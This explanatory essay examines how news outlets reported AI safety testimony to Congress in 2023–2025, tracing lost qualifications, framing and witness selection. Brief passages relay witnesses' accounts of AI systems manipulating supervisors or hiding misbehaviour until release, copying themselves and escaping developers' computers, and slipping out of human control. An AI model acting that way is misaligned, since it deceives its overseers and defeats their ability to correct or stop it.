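# How journalists report AI safety testimony to the US Congress, and what the reporting does

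## How does testimony to Congress become news?

A congressional hearing is a public session in which a committee of the US Congress takes statements from invited witnesses, questions them and keeps an official record. Committees hold hearings to gather information before writing laws, to check on government and industry, and to draw attention to a subject. Since 2023 they have called AI researchers, company executives and former employees to testify about AI safety, a field that aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through deliberate misuse or because human control fails. Most people, including most lawmakers, learn of this testimony from news reports. A 300-word wire story has room for three or four sentences from a witness who may have filed six pages, so someone has to choose which sentences to include.

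### How a hearing works

Witnesses cannot volunteer to testify. Committee staff identify candidates and often interview them before the chair sends a formal invitation, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The chair belongs to the majority party, so that party has more say over the hearing's date, title and witness list. Committees generally look for a range of views, but they may invite only one side, and they sometimes include a celebrity to attract coverage. In the House, the minority party can demand a day for its own witnesses, though the majority usually negotiates and invites some of them without such a demand, according to the Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025) examines how partisan incentives affect who gets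 to inform Congress.

Reporters can tell from a hearing's title what kind of story to expect. *AI Hearings* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, summarised four hearings from that September: whether federal law should override state AI rules, harm from chatbots, AI and the economy, and AI in finance. Testimony about human extinction would have been off topic at all four. In July 2026 the newsletter Franklin Square Tech Weekly listed a Senate hearing on "The Impact of AI on the Workforce" next to another whose title began "The AI Deception Machine".

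Witnesses before most Senate committees must file written testimony at least a day ahead. Committees seldom limit its length but do limit speaking time, and witnesses usually deliver a short version, by custom about five minutes long. Senators then take turns asking questions, often alternating between the parties and often using questions drafted by staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) notes that some committees allow each senator five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn. For a public hearing, the committee has 21 business days to post a transcript or recording online. Most committees post the witnesses' statements much sooner, according to the U.S. Senate website, though often without the questions. A reporter who files the same afternoon therefore works from the written statements, the live video and any advance copies of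 speeches that offices have sent out.

### Two terms from AI safety

On 25 July 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony on how to regulate AI from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All three used terms that journalists seldom explain.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* (Aguirre, 2023), a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, lists three ways AI could cause such harm: misuse, unintended consequences, and misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people value.

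Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system, which can happen even if the system is not conscious or hostile. Russell told the senators that the core problem is a machine pursuing a fixed objective that its designers specified wrongly, just as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. He added that with large language models, nobody even knows what the objectives are.

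### One warning, from the written page to the video clip

Amodei's main warning that day was instead about people misusing AI, above all in biology. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) placed this risk two to three years away, later than bias and misinformation, which were already present, and sooner than autonomous systems that might threaten humanity. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that textbooks leave out. Current systems could supply some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating over the next two to three years, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that AI would supply them all, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

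That forecast contains a limit on what AI could do in 2023, a likelihood, a date and a condition. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that when Amodei spoke, he kept the first three parts but left out the condition, a clause about guardrails. Listeners could still infer it because he went straight on to ask for regulation, but anyone quoting the sentence alone would be quoting an unconditional prediction. The date had already begun to change. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat chairing the hearing, had read the written statements beforehand and told the room that several witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away.

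Senators asked questions in seven-minute rounds, which loosened the wording further. *Transcript* (Hendrix 2023), published by the nonprofit site Tech Policy Press, records Blumenthal asking about superhuman AI that might create a pandemic virus on its own. Amodei's reply refers to biological risks that are "likely to come in two to three years". A risk can be substantial without the event being likely, as with a one-in-five chance of mass death. Late in the hearing, Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked each witness for one or two recommendations. Amodei named 2025 and 2026 as the years to aim for and said that without restraints on AI "we're gonna have a really bad time". This restated the condition in the original forecast, but more loosely and much later in the hearing. Much of the time in between was spent on elections, Google's stake in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan and the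 pay of contractors in Kenya.

Bartz (2023) covered the hearing for Reuters in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. Bartz quoted Amodei as saying that AI tools could fill in some of the steps, but ended the quotation before "incompletely and unreliably". The story conveyed part of that qualification by making clear that AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon. It described the risk as "medium-term" without explaining that Amodei meant two to three years. It also left out Amodei's three policy proposals and did not mention Bengio or Russell.

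Some of this may have happened before the reporter began writing. Bartz quoted Blumenthal as saying in his opening remarks, "The experts building these systems are warning of human extinction." Blumenthal did speak of extinction, but that sentence is not in the official record of the opening. Another quoted line, about using the hearing "to write laws", matches what Axios (2023) had sent its subscribers hours before the session, but in the room Blumenthal said "real laws, enforceable laws". Amodei's quotations also differ slightly from the record. Bartz most likely worked partly from texts that the speakers' offices had sent out in advance. If so, the missing qualification may have been missing from those texts too.

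Reuters is a wire service that sells the same text to many outlets, each of which can write its own headline. The Turkish broadcaster TRT World ran the story under *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023), adding "that could cause human extinction", and the line beneath the headline called Amodei a senator. An editor had combined Blumenthal's general remark with Amodei's specific one, although Amodei had put extinction in a separate category with a different cause and a later date.

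Newsletter writers focused on other topics. In its preview, Axios told readers to expect Amodei to discuss "constitutional AI", Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles, and did not mention biology. A day after the hearing, The Information, which covers the technology business, put Anthropic's relationship with Google in its headline and opened with how well informed the senators had seemed.

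Video clips preserve tone and exact words but omit what came before and after. Senators' offices often choose where to cut them. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), offered Hawley's statements and questions and listed the subjects as Big Tech, supply chains and offshoring. Senator Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, posted three videos of Blumenthal's questioning with a written summary. According to the summary, Amodei thought funding for enforcement would be key to preventing "truly autonomous models". The summary's account of that exchange left out that Amodei had begun with the biological risks and had also asked for money to measure dangers. The problem predates AI testimony. An article in The Conversation about the 2022 hearings on the Capitol attack observed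 that the committee's video interviews yielded clips that anyone could easily separate from the hearings and share.

### Who the reports are for

Other news organisations treated the same forecast differently. Bloomberg's wire story was *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). Fox News published *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* (Kasperowicz, 2023), and The Washington Times (2023) ran its own report. The Indianapolis Business Journal (IBJ) republished a Washington Post story as *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*.

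| Version | Limit on AI in 2023 | Likelihood | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written testimony | "incompletely and unreliably" | "substantial risk" | 2–3 years | if guardrails are missing |
| Spoken statement | same | same | 2–3 years | none |
| Bartz, Reuters | "not yet capable" | "could" | "medium-term" | none |
| Bloomberg | none | "possibility" | "medium term" | none |
| Kasperowicz, Fox News | same as spoken | "substantial risk" | 2–3 years | none |
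| The Washington Times | same as spoken | "substantial risk" | 2–3 years | none |
| IBJ | none | "could" | "as little as two years", later "two or three" | a general warning, quoted separately |

Wire reporters write fast and short for editors who may cut from the bottom, but their stories still differ. Bloomberg opened with a broader and more alarming claim than Reuters, that AI was much closer than expected to overtaking human intelligence, and still included the proposals on supply chains and testing. National newspapers and broadcasters write for the general public and can run longer, and they use the space differently. Kasperowicz gave nearly all of it to Amodei, which left room for his qualifications and all three proposals, but reported nothing that Bengio or Russell said. The IBJ story was broader but left out Amodei's qualifications. It covered all three witnesses and was the only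 one of the five to report that other researchers doubted the short timelines, and that sceptics thought such talk might help companies sell their products.

Policy newsletters serve people who follow legislation for a living, such as lobbyists, company policy staff and congressional aides. These readers want to know what a committee will do next, and many newsletter items are previews. The technology trade press writes for the industry and its investors, who may care more about a question on Google's shareholding than about a forecast on pathogens.

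Researchers and campaign groups also publish on their own sites without an outside editor, and they usually take a position. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) is a selection of quotations about global security risks, though the group told readers that the hearing had also covered privacy, misinformation and jobs. Committees have adopted the format too. The Committee on House Administration posted its own "top takeaways" from a 2026 hearing on AI. Some accounts are now written by AI. Citizen Portal's *Mr. Griffith presses witnesses on AI political bias, cites Washington Post study* (2026) carries a notice that AI wrote it and that AI makes mistakes.

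Money and time affect how testimony becomes news. In CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, looked at early coverage of chatbots. In the article, a technology reporter blamed "breathless" stories on shrinking newsrooms and the need for search traffic, and an ethicist said that coverage tends to follow what companies say their technology will do.

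### Frames, agendas and the range of opinion

The media scholar Robert Entman defined framing in 1993 as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent, so that a text promotes a particular view of a problem, its causes, how to judge it and what to do about it. Hawley and Amodei both warned of danger on 25 July. Hawley saw the problem as a handful of giant corporations, and one of his remedies was the right to sue them. Amodei was concerned with malicious users and called for mandatory testing. A reporter who builds the story on either account has chosen a frame, even if every quotation is accurate.

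Agenda-setting concerns which issues people think about at all. In a 1972 study, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared the issues that 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, called most important during the 1968 presidential campaign with the issues that the news covered most. The two rankings were almost identical, though this does not prove that the coverage came first. The Tow Center found that American television stations began running nearly daily stories on chatbots in early 2023. Such frequent coverage could convince viewers that AI is a pressing issue without giving them an opinion on how to regulate it.

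In 1990, Lance Bennett proposed that reporters tend to limit the range of views in the news to the range that officials express, which he called indexing. The Reuters story fits this pattern. Bartz quoted one invited witness and two senators, and because Democrats and Republicans were both alarmed, the story included no one who wasn't. The Post's reporters included a wider range of views by adding sceptics from outside the hearing.

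Four frames recur in coverage of AI, and the July hearing had material for each. In the loss-of-control frame, AI may escape human control and, in the extreme case, cause extinction. Russell asked how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. The competition frame presents AI as a contest between countries, as when Hawley asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply of chips. The innovation frame covers growth, productivity and new products, and Russell valued general-purpose AI at 14 quadrillion dollars or more. The ethics frame covers fairness, privacy, rights and other social concerns. Hawley raised one such concern when he said that Kenyan contractors earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour for screening violent and sexual material for OpenAI.

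Amodei's biological warning fits poorly among the four. It describes people deliberately using AI to do harm, with the AI working as they intended, so it is closer to a warning about weapons proliferation than one about loss of control. But for an editor, loss of control is the closest familiar frame for mass death caused by AI, which may be why a forecast about terrorists was given a headline about extinction.

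## Who is invited to testify, and what do senators take from them?

The week before the September 2024 hearing, reporters already knew roughly what kind of story to expect. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had announced the title, "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", named four witnesses and promised their first-hand experience of the industry (*Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, 2024). Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and a chair has the final say over who is invited (Ban, Park and You, *How Are Politicians Informed?*).

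The witnesses' job titles also helped set the theme. The Senate Judiciary Committee's witness list, *Oversight of AI* (2024), described Margaret Mitchell as a former Google researcher, although Mitchell was by then chief ethics scientist at another AI company, Hugging Face. Blumenthal mentioned Mitchell's current job during the hearing, but later said that all four witnesses had left AI companies over safety concerns.

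The July 2023 panel had one chief executive and two professors, and the chief executive got more attention even before anyone testified. Axios built its preview around Anthropic's reputation for caution and listed the witnesses as "Anthropic's Dario Amodei and two professors". After the hearing, Patrick's (2023) video for The Independent, *Anthropic CEO testifies to Senate as lawmakers consider AI regulations*, mentioned only Amodei's testimony in its title.

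### Six hearings and 21 witnesses

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony into themes, looking for shared ideas about AI that rested on faith in technological progress or on industry's view of the public interest.

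That purpose affects what the study can show. Leach looked for industry-friendly ideas and found them, but doesn't count how often they came up or how often someone disputed them. No second person coded the passages to check the themes. Leach also writes openly as a critic, who holds that AI models copy rather than learn and that the industry's promises are hype. None of this makes the findings wrong, and anyone can check the quotations against the public record of the hearings.

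Leach says that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but the numbers in the paper do not agree. The text counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, while the appendix lists 21 people. Eight of the 21 worked for technology companies and have no other label. Three more (Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Mitchell) have an industry label alongside an academic or research one, which makes 11. Adding Helen Toner and William Saunders, whom the appendix lists as formerly in industry, makes 13. The appendix overlooks David Evan Harris, who told the senators he worked at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, according to Hendrix's transcript, and including him makes 14.

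"Ten of sixteen" probably comes from a draft that covered only the first five hearings, since Leach's findings quote nothing from the sixth. Ten witnesses at those five hearings had a current industry label, but the total was 17, not 16. The proportion barely changes, since ten of 16 and 13 of 21 are both about 62 per cent. But the 13 include Toner and Saunders as industry representatives, and both had come to criticise the industry.

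Leach has no comparison group, so the study cannot show whether this share is unusual. Ban and colleagues classified 755,540 congressional witnesses from 1960 to 2018 and found that about 17 per cent came from business, including trade associations. By the same standard, 11 of Leach's 21 witnesses came from business, three of them from the news media. About a third of the 21 came from universities and think tanks, compared with 8 per cent in the larger dataset. About four of every 21 witnesses in that dataset spoke for a nonprofit, a membership association or a labour union, while at these hearings only Harris might count as doing so. The subcommittee therefore heard unusually often from companies and professors, and seldom from organised groups of people affected by AI.

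Even this comparison is rough, because the larger dataset covers every subject from farming to defence. A comparison with hearings on other new technologies would be fairer. Ban and colleagues also found that committees invite more researchers when they are exploring a subject than when they are considering a particular bill, which may partly explain the number of professors.

### Three shared ideas

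Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators also expressed. The examples below are from Leach, with dates added.

| Idea | Witness | Senator |
|---|---|---|
| AI will bring enormous benefits | Sam Altman, OpenAI, May 2023: tools could "one day" help with climate change and cancer | Richard Blumenthal, July 2023: "enormously productive uses", such as curing cancer |
| AI is inevitable | William Dally, Nvidia, September 2023: "The AI genie is already out of the bottle" | Cory Booker, May 2023: "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle" |
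| AI should reflect American values | Rijul Gupta, DeepMedia, April 2024: Congress should not adopt "the Chinese model" | Chris Coons, May 2023: AI should strengthen "open markets, open societies, and democracy" |

According to Leach, senators took these ideas from industry, but the dates fit that account only for the first pair. Booker talked about the genie four months before Dally did, judging by the date on the Tech Policy Press transcript of Dally's hearing, and Coons spoke almost a year before Gupta. Leach also quotes Altman and IBM's Christina Montgomery, who testified the day Booker and Coons spoke and may have influenced them. It is just as possible that everyone was repeating what people in Washington already said.

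Leach's version has some precedent. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), which Leach draws on, Ari Waldman found that technology executives had promoted the same narrow idea of privacy, as a matter of consumer choice, at more than fifteen Senate hearings. Federal regulators later used that idea in their own guidance. To show the same for AI, someone would have to trace an idea from a witness to a senator who had not expressed it before.

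Some of the quotations also mean something different in context. Leach quotes Amy Klobuchar's phrase about an "American way of putting things in place" and then presents Gupta's case for a market-driven approach as if it explained what Klobuchar meant. In the official record, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Klobuchar was asking for "guardrails" so that the United States would stop deferring to other countries' rules. Leach correctly reports that Blumenthal dismissed a pause in AI development, which Bengio and Stuart Russell had both supported in an open letter, but also says Blumenthal would not consider regulation to slow AI or limit its developers' power. At that same hearing, Blumenthal proposed licences for high-risk AI development, independent audits and a new agency. He thought AI was coming anyway and argued that this was a reason to regulate it.

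### How qualifications get lost

Leach found that senators often repeated a witness's claim without its qualifications. In May 2023 Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI was building tools that might one day help with problems such as climate change and curing cancer. He then added, according to Hendrix's transcript, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." Ten weeks later, closing the July hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer, treating diseases and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", but did not mention that AI could not yet do them.

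This loss looks smaller in the official record. Leach's quotation leaves out a qualification later in Blumenthal's sentence, which goes on to describe "a vast variety of potentially productive uses". Blumenthal had also opened the hearing by speaking of the "potential for benefits in curing diseases". So he kept the point that these benefits were only possible, but lost the point that they were still out of reach. He also may not have been echoing Altman, since hopes of curing cancer with AI were common and Amodei had said that same afternoon that AI would speed up medical research.

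Leach looked for lost qualifications only in claims about benefits, but warnings lost them too. Bengio told the July hearing that AI might reach human-level intelligence "within a few years or decades". Blumenthal later said of superhuman AI, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away," and added that it was "perhaps just a couple of years away". When Bengio next spoke, he politely but clearly corrected this, saying that the timeline was very uncertain and "could also be a couple of decades". Leach quotes Blumenthal's "a couple of years away" without Bengio's reply.

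Something similar happened in September 2024 with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Toner defined as AI roughly as smart or capable as a human. Toner testified that many people inside the leading companies thought they might build it in 10 or 20 years, and that some believed it could be only one to three years away. Blumenthal, who spoke first, mentioned the longer range but presented the shortest estimate as the current one, calling one to three years "the latest prediction".

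Senators also simplify testimony because they need something they can explain to voters. At the same hearing, John Kennedy asked Harris about several ways to identify AI-generated content, including visible labels, hidden signals in an image and databases of digital fingerprints. Kennedy called them all "forms of notice" and cut in when Harris began to disagree. The difference mattered because hidden signals do not notify anyone unless someone has software to detect them. But Kennedy's version is shorter, and a reporter who needs a quotation from an elected official may well choose it.

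### Loss of control in July 2023

All three July witnesses talked about losing control of AI, and for Russell it was the main subject. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, told the senators that the problem of control had been the focus of a decade's research. In the spoken testimony, Russell quoted the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control once they outstripped human abilities. Russell compared the response so far to sending an out-of-office reply to an alien civilisation that had emailed to say it was on its way. Russell's proposals included a kill switch that must operate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself, and compulsory recalls of systems that break the rules.

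According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Bengio ranked loss of control of superhuman AI among the more worrying future risks, beyond discrimination and disinformation. This could happen without malice if a system developed strategies that conflicted with human values. Bengio estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but did not estimate how likely one would be without such regulation, so the figure doesn't measure the size of the risk. Bengio wanted nonprofit laboratories in several allied countries to develop defences against the remaining danger.

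Amodei expected the danger from autonomous AI to come after the biological one, but he told the senators it might not come much later. Blumenthal asked about AutoGPT, an early attempt to turn chatbots into AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. Amodei answered that such systems were not yet very effective but showed where the technology was heading, which he found "quite concerning".

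Senator Blumenthal liked Russell's email story and began the questioning with it, saying that people must get back to the office and answer. He ended the same sentence by warning of what AI will do "if we don't do something to control it". His office put that warning at the top of its summary as his own words. His first question, however, was about the 2024 election, and the summary also began with election security. A reporter who relied on the summary would have seen the word "control" immediately, but not Russell's explanation of why control might fail.

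News organisations gave loss of control much less space than biological weapons, and some left out Russell and Bengio. Some coverage mentioned extinction, usually without explaining how AI might cause it. Reporters probably preferred Amodei's warning because he headed a company and supported the warning with a test and a date. Russell offered no date, and the danger he described was harder to picture than a biological attack.

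People who already cared about the subject came away with a different impression. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss risks from AI, said the hearing had spent "a surprising amount" of time on existential risk. The writer had planned to note only a handful of quotations. The Center for AI Policy praised the "substantive discussion of existential risks". Leach, working from the same hearing, quotes nothing from Amodei and mentions Bengio only as a signatory of the pause letter. Russell appears mainly as the source of an estimate that AI could be worth $14 quadrillion, so a reader who knew the hearing only from Leach's paper would think Russell had come to promote AI. In the record, Russell's next point is Turing's warning.

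### Loss of control in September 2024

The insiders gave blunter warnings and first-hand accounts of how companies handled safety. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified that many people at the top companies believed AGI could, at worst, "lead to literal human extinction". Toner did not claim to know how soon such systems would arrive or how hard they would be to control.

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) opens with the text of his spoken statement, which made it easy to quote. Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI, told the senators that no one knew how to make sure AGI would be safe and controlled. He said human supervisors trained AI by rewarding it when it appeared to do the right thing, and a more capable system might learn to manipulate them or hide its misbehaviour until the company released it. OpenAI had set up a team to work on this problem, but it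 no longer existed, and its leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources.

Witnesses and senators at this hearing also argued against the ideas that Leach describes as shared. Josh Hawley said that executives who made rosy predictions "always seem to have a very significant financial interest" in them. Toner said that companies used competition with China as an "all-purpose excuse to not regulate". Harris insisted that it was not too late to act, a point that the witnesses and Blumenthal kept making by saying that the horses had not left the barn. Mitchell doubted whether AGI was a sensible goal and preferred systems built for specific tasks. Leach's account fits the earlier hearings better than this one, where the subcommittee had invited critics.

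Specialist outlets emphasized different parts of the hearing. The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* put Saunders's shortest timeline in the headline. TechTarget, which covers business technology, also reported the three years but included his caveat that significant gaps remained. It described the danger that AI might carry out cyberattacks by itself and help make new biological weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) began with the need for oversight and then turned to Saunders's complaint about weak security at OpenAI. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended, stressed that there was still time to act. An opinion article in TIME used Saunders's timeline to argue that time might be running out. None of the first three outlets made extinction a main point, although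 Toner had raised it in the hearing's first witness statement.

Saunders gave a probability only near the end of the hearing, after Blumenthal asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders saw at least a 10 per cent chance of something that could be catastrophically dangerous within about three years, but said it would probably take longer. Harris replied that the date might not matter much to the senators. Harris worked on bias, election deepfakes and harm to children, and had been to conferences with researchers trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity. Harris said the two groups hardly disagreed on policy, because both wanted companies to register their systems, obtain licences and accept liability for harm.

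## Why did Sam Altman's testimony read so differently in 2023 and 2025?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023 and returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. Most reporters described him after the first hearing as asking the government to regulate his own company, and after the second as wanting it not to interfere in a race with China. In 2023 Fortune ran an Associated Press story under the headline *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023). Two years later, Fortune's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (Goldman, 2025) reported his fear that ill-considered rules would slow America down.

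Altman may have changed his message, the senators may have wanted to hear something else, or reporters may have picked out different parts of similar testimony. The transcripts help distinguish these explanations.

### What the witnesses proposed in 2023

The first hearing, before Richard Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee, was titled "Rules for Artificial Intelligence". Blumenthal called it the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI". Altman testified beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, they disagreed about what the rules should cover and who should enforce them.

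| | Altman | Marcus | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | Yes, to grant and withdraw licences | Yes, with power to recall products | No, existing regulators should act |
| What to regulate | Models above a threshold | Systems that companies release to huge numbers of people | High-risk uses, whatever the technology |
| Main check | Safety tests before release, plus independent audits | A safety review like the one for new medicines | Impact assessments and disclosure |
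| Beyond the US | A body like the UN's nuclear agency | A global agency and a shared research centre | No proposal of her own |

Altman had proposed requiring a licence for AI models above a certain threshold, and Senator Jon Ossoff asked him where Congress should set it. Altman replied that the easiest way would be to measure the computing power that goes into a model, although the limit would have to change as methods became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs, or helping to create new biological agents. Small companies, independent researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, would mostly stay below the threshold.

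He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for artificial general intelligence (AGI), not the models of 2023, and that he wasn't sure how far away AGI was.

Montgomery resisted the idea of a new agency when Lindsey Graham pressed her. "IBM says we don't need an agency. Interesting," Graham said. Later Cory Booker asked if she could at least imagine needing a nimble agency to monitor AI, and she answered, "Oh, absolutely." A reporter could have quoted either exchange accurately, but the two would have given readers different ideas of IBM's position.

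### Which sentences became headlines

The most quoted lines of the day came from a question that Altman had at first avoided. Blumenthal read out an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which Blumenthal called "really my biggest nightmare", and asked Altman for his. Altman talked about jobs, but Marcus later told the senators that Altman's worst fear was not employment and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is".

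Altman said only then that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". ABC News put the second remark in the headline of Zahn's *OpenAI CEO warns Senate* (2023), and the Washington Post used the first in the headline of Zakrzewski, Lima and Oremus's *CEO behind ChatGPT warns Congress AI could cause 'harm to the world'*. Both quotations are accurate, but the headlines make a vague answer sound like a warning that Altman had come to deliver. In a later version of the Associated Press story, O'Brien was more informative, reporting that someone had pressed Altman on his worst fear and that he "mostly avoided specifics".

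Other outlets found quite different news in the same three hours. AllSides' *OpenAI CEO Calls for AI Regulation in Senate Hearing* (2023), a page that compares coverage across the political spectrum, put three stories side by side:

- Axios called Altman's request for regulation "historic", a word that both Senator Dick Durbin and Marcus had used in the room.
- The Washington Examiner led with his prediction that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, would "entirely automate away some jobs". The headline left out the better jobs that he expected to replace them, though the story included them.
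- Reuters led with the danger to elections.

AllSides concluded that left-leaning outlets were more likely to emphasise Altman's call for regulation, while right-leaning outlets were more likely to emphasise his warning that AI could go wrong. That pattern looks doubtful, because ABC and the Post both put the warning in their headlines and neither is on the right.

The Associated Press story focused on the proposal for an agency. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023) is one of many copies of that story. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023) was unusual in naming IBM in the headline. Its opening correctly said that both companies wanted heavier regulation, but made them sound more united than they were.

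### Who got the space, and what went missing

The Post gave Marcus fairly good coverage. Five of the story's 31 paragraphs concern him, including his complaint that OpenAI had become "beholden" to Microsoft, its main investor. Montgomery appears once, in a list of witnesses. Another three paragraphs cover Altman's private meetings with lawmakers, including a dinner for about 60 of them the night before the hearing. This reporting was useful because it helped explain why the senators were so friendly, with information that no transcript could supply.

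The early Associated Press story on Fortune's site had the opposite balance. O'Brien quoted Montgomery's case for "precision regulation" from an advance copy of her remarks but mentioned Marcus only as a signatory of the open letter calling for a pause. The page is timestamped 9:57 a.m., three minutes before the hearing's scheduled start, but someone must have updated the text later, because it describes Blumenthal's opening. A later version, in the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, set out all three positions in a few lines. The copy on the website of the American broadcaster PBS noted that Montgomery disagreed with the other two. So how much readers learned about the disagreement depended partly on which version their local editor used.

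Altman's licensing proposal lost the most detail when journalists shortened his testimony. Zakrzewski and colleagues reported the proposed agency, safety standards and audits but did not mention licences. The New York Times report, as carried by the Deccan Herald, mentioned licences but described the threshold for needing one only as "large-scale AI models". It also correctly credited Marcus with the idea of an agency, which he had proposed to Durbin before Graham raised it with Altman.

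One test Altman proposed was whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. The German broadcaster DW quoted his wording in *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. The Post described tests of whether models "could go rogue and start acting on their own". The Post's wording is easier to read but less exact, because a model can act on its own without copying itself.

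Copyright got better coverage. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked Altman to promise not to train models on musicians' work without their consent. He agreed that creators deserve control over their work but made no such promise. The Post reported that he had "dodged" the request and had also sidestepped calls to disclose what data OpenAI used for training.

Nobody discussed the working conditions of the people who label and screen that data, so reporters could not have quoted anyone on the subject. Senator Chris Coons mentioned that humans identify harmful content so that a model can learn to avoid it, but he did not ask who they were or what they earned. Blumenthal put into the record a letter from a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises staff and contractors at Google's parent company, but no one mentioned the letter aloud.

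### Too much about the far future, or too little?

Within days, critics complained that the hearing had focused on the wrong dangers. *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, an interview on the public radio show On the Media, featured Will Oremus, one of the Post's three reporters. He distinguished between fears that AI will become too clever to control and fears about what flawed systems already do, such as making biased decisions or giving bad medical advice. The hearing, he said, "really focused more on the speculative harms". He warned listeners to be wary of a story in which the man building the most powerful AI will also save people from it. The Atlantic made a similar criticism under the headline "Hiding Behind the AI Apocalypse".

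The transcript doesn't support Oremus's description of the hearing. Near the end, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman agreed that "we spent most of the time today on current risks". When Josh Hawley listed the dangers raised so far, he named lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections, but not human extinction.

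The criticism fits the coverage better than it fits the hearing, and that includes the story Oremus helped write. The story mentioned "nearly three hours of discussion of potentially catastrophic harms", and its headline included the phrase "harm to the world". Readers who knew the hearing only from such reports could easily have thought that the senators spent the morning discussing the end of the world.

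Oremus had a stronger case about the witness list. Former members of Google's ethical AI team had warned years earlier about biased training data and large models' energy use, but none of them testified at the hearing. One, Margaret Mitchell, testified to the subcommittee 16 months later. But Oremus also told listeners that Altman did not think AI companies should be liable when their models' output misleads someone. Graham had asked whether people could sue a company whose AI ruined their lives, and Altman replied, "Yes. I think there needs to be clear responsibility by the companies." Altman was vague about the details and may have hoped for weak rules, but he did not reject liability.

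People who worry about extinction had reason for the opposite complaint. Blumenthal had read out a sentence about the survival of humanity and interpreted it as being about jobs. Altman never repeated or explained it. Senator John Kennedy came closest to the subject when he asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology "to kill all of us". Altman replied with his self-copying test. The Post quoted a different part of the exchange, in which Kennedy appealed to the witnesses to "tell us how to get this right".

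So both sides could feel that the hearing had neglected them. It dealt mainly with present or near-term harms, as Oremus wanted. But the headlines suggested an unspecified catastrophe, which could not satisfy anyone who had thought seriously about extinction.

### A hearing about winning

By May 2025 Republicans controlled the Senate and Donald Trump was back in the White House. Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, had named the hearing "Winning the AI Race". In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), Cruz said the hearing would help find ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". The other witnesses were Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four witnesses ran or helped run companies that stood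 to gain from more data centres, and several of the companies did business with one another. The panel had no independent critic like Gary Marcus, who had testified alongside Altman in 2023.
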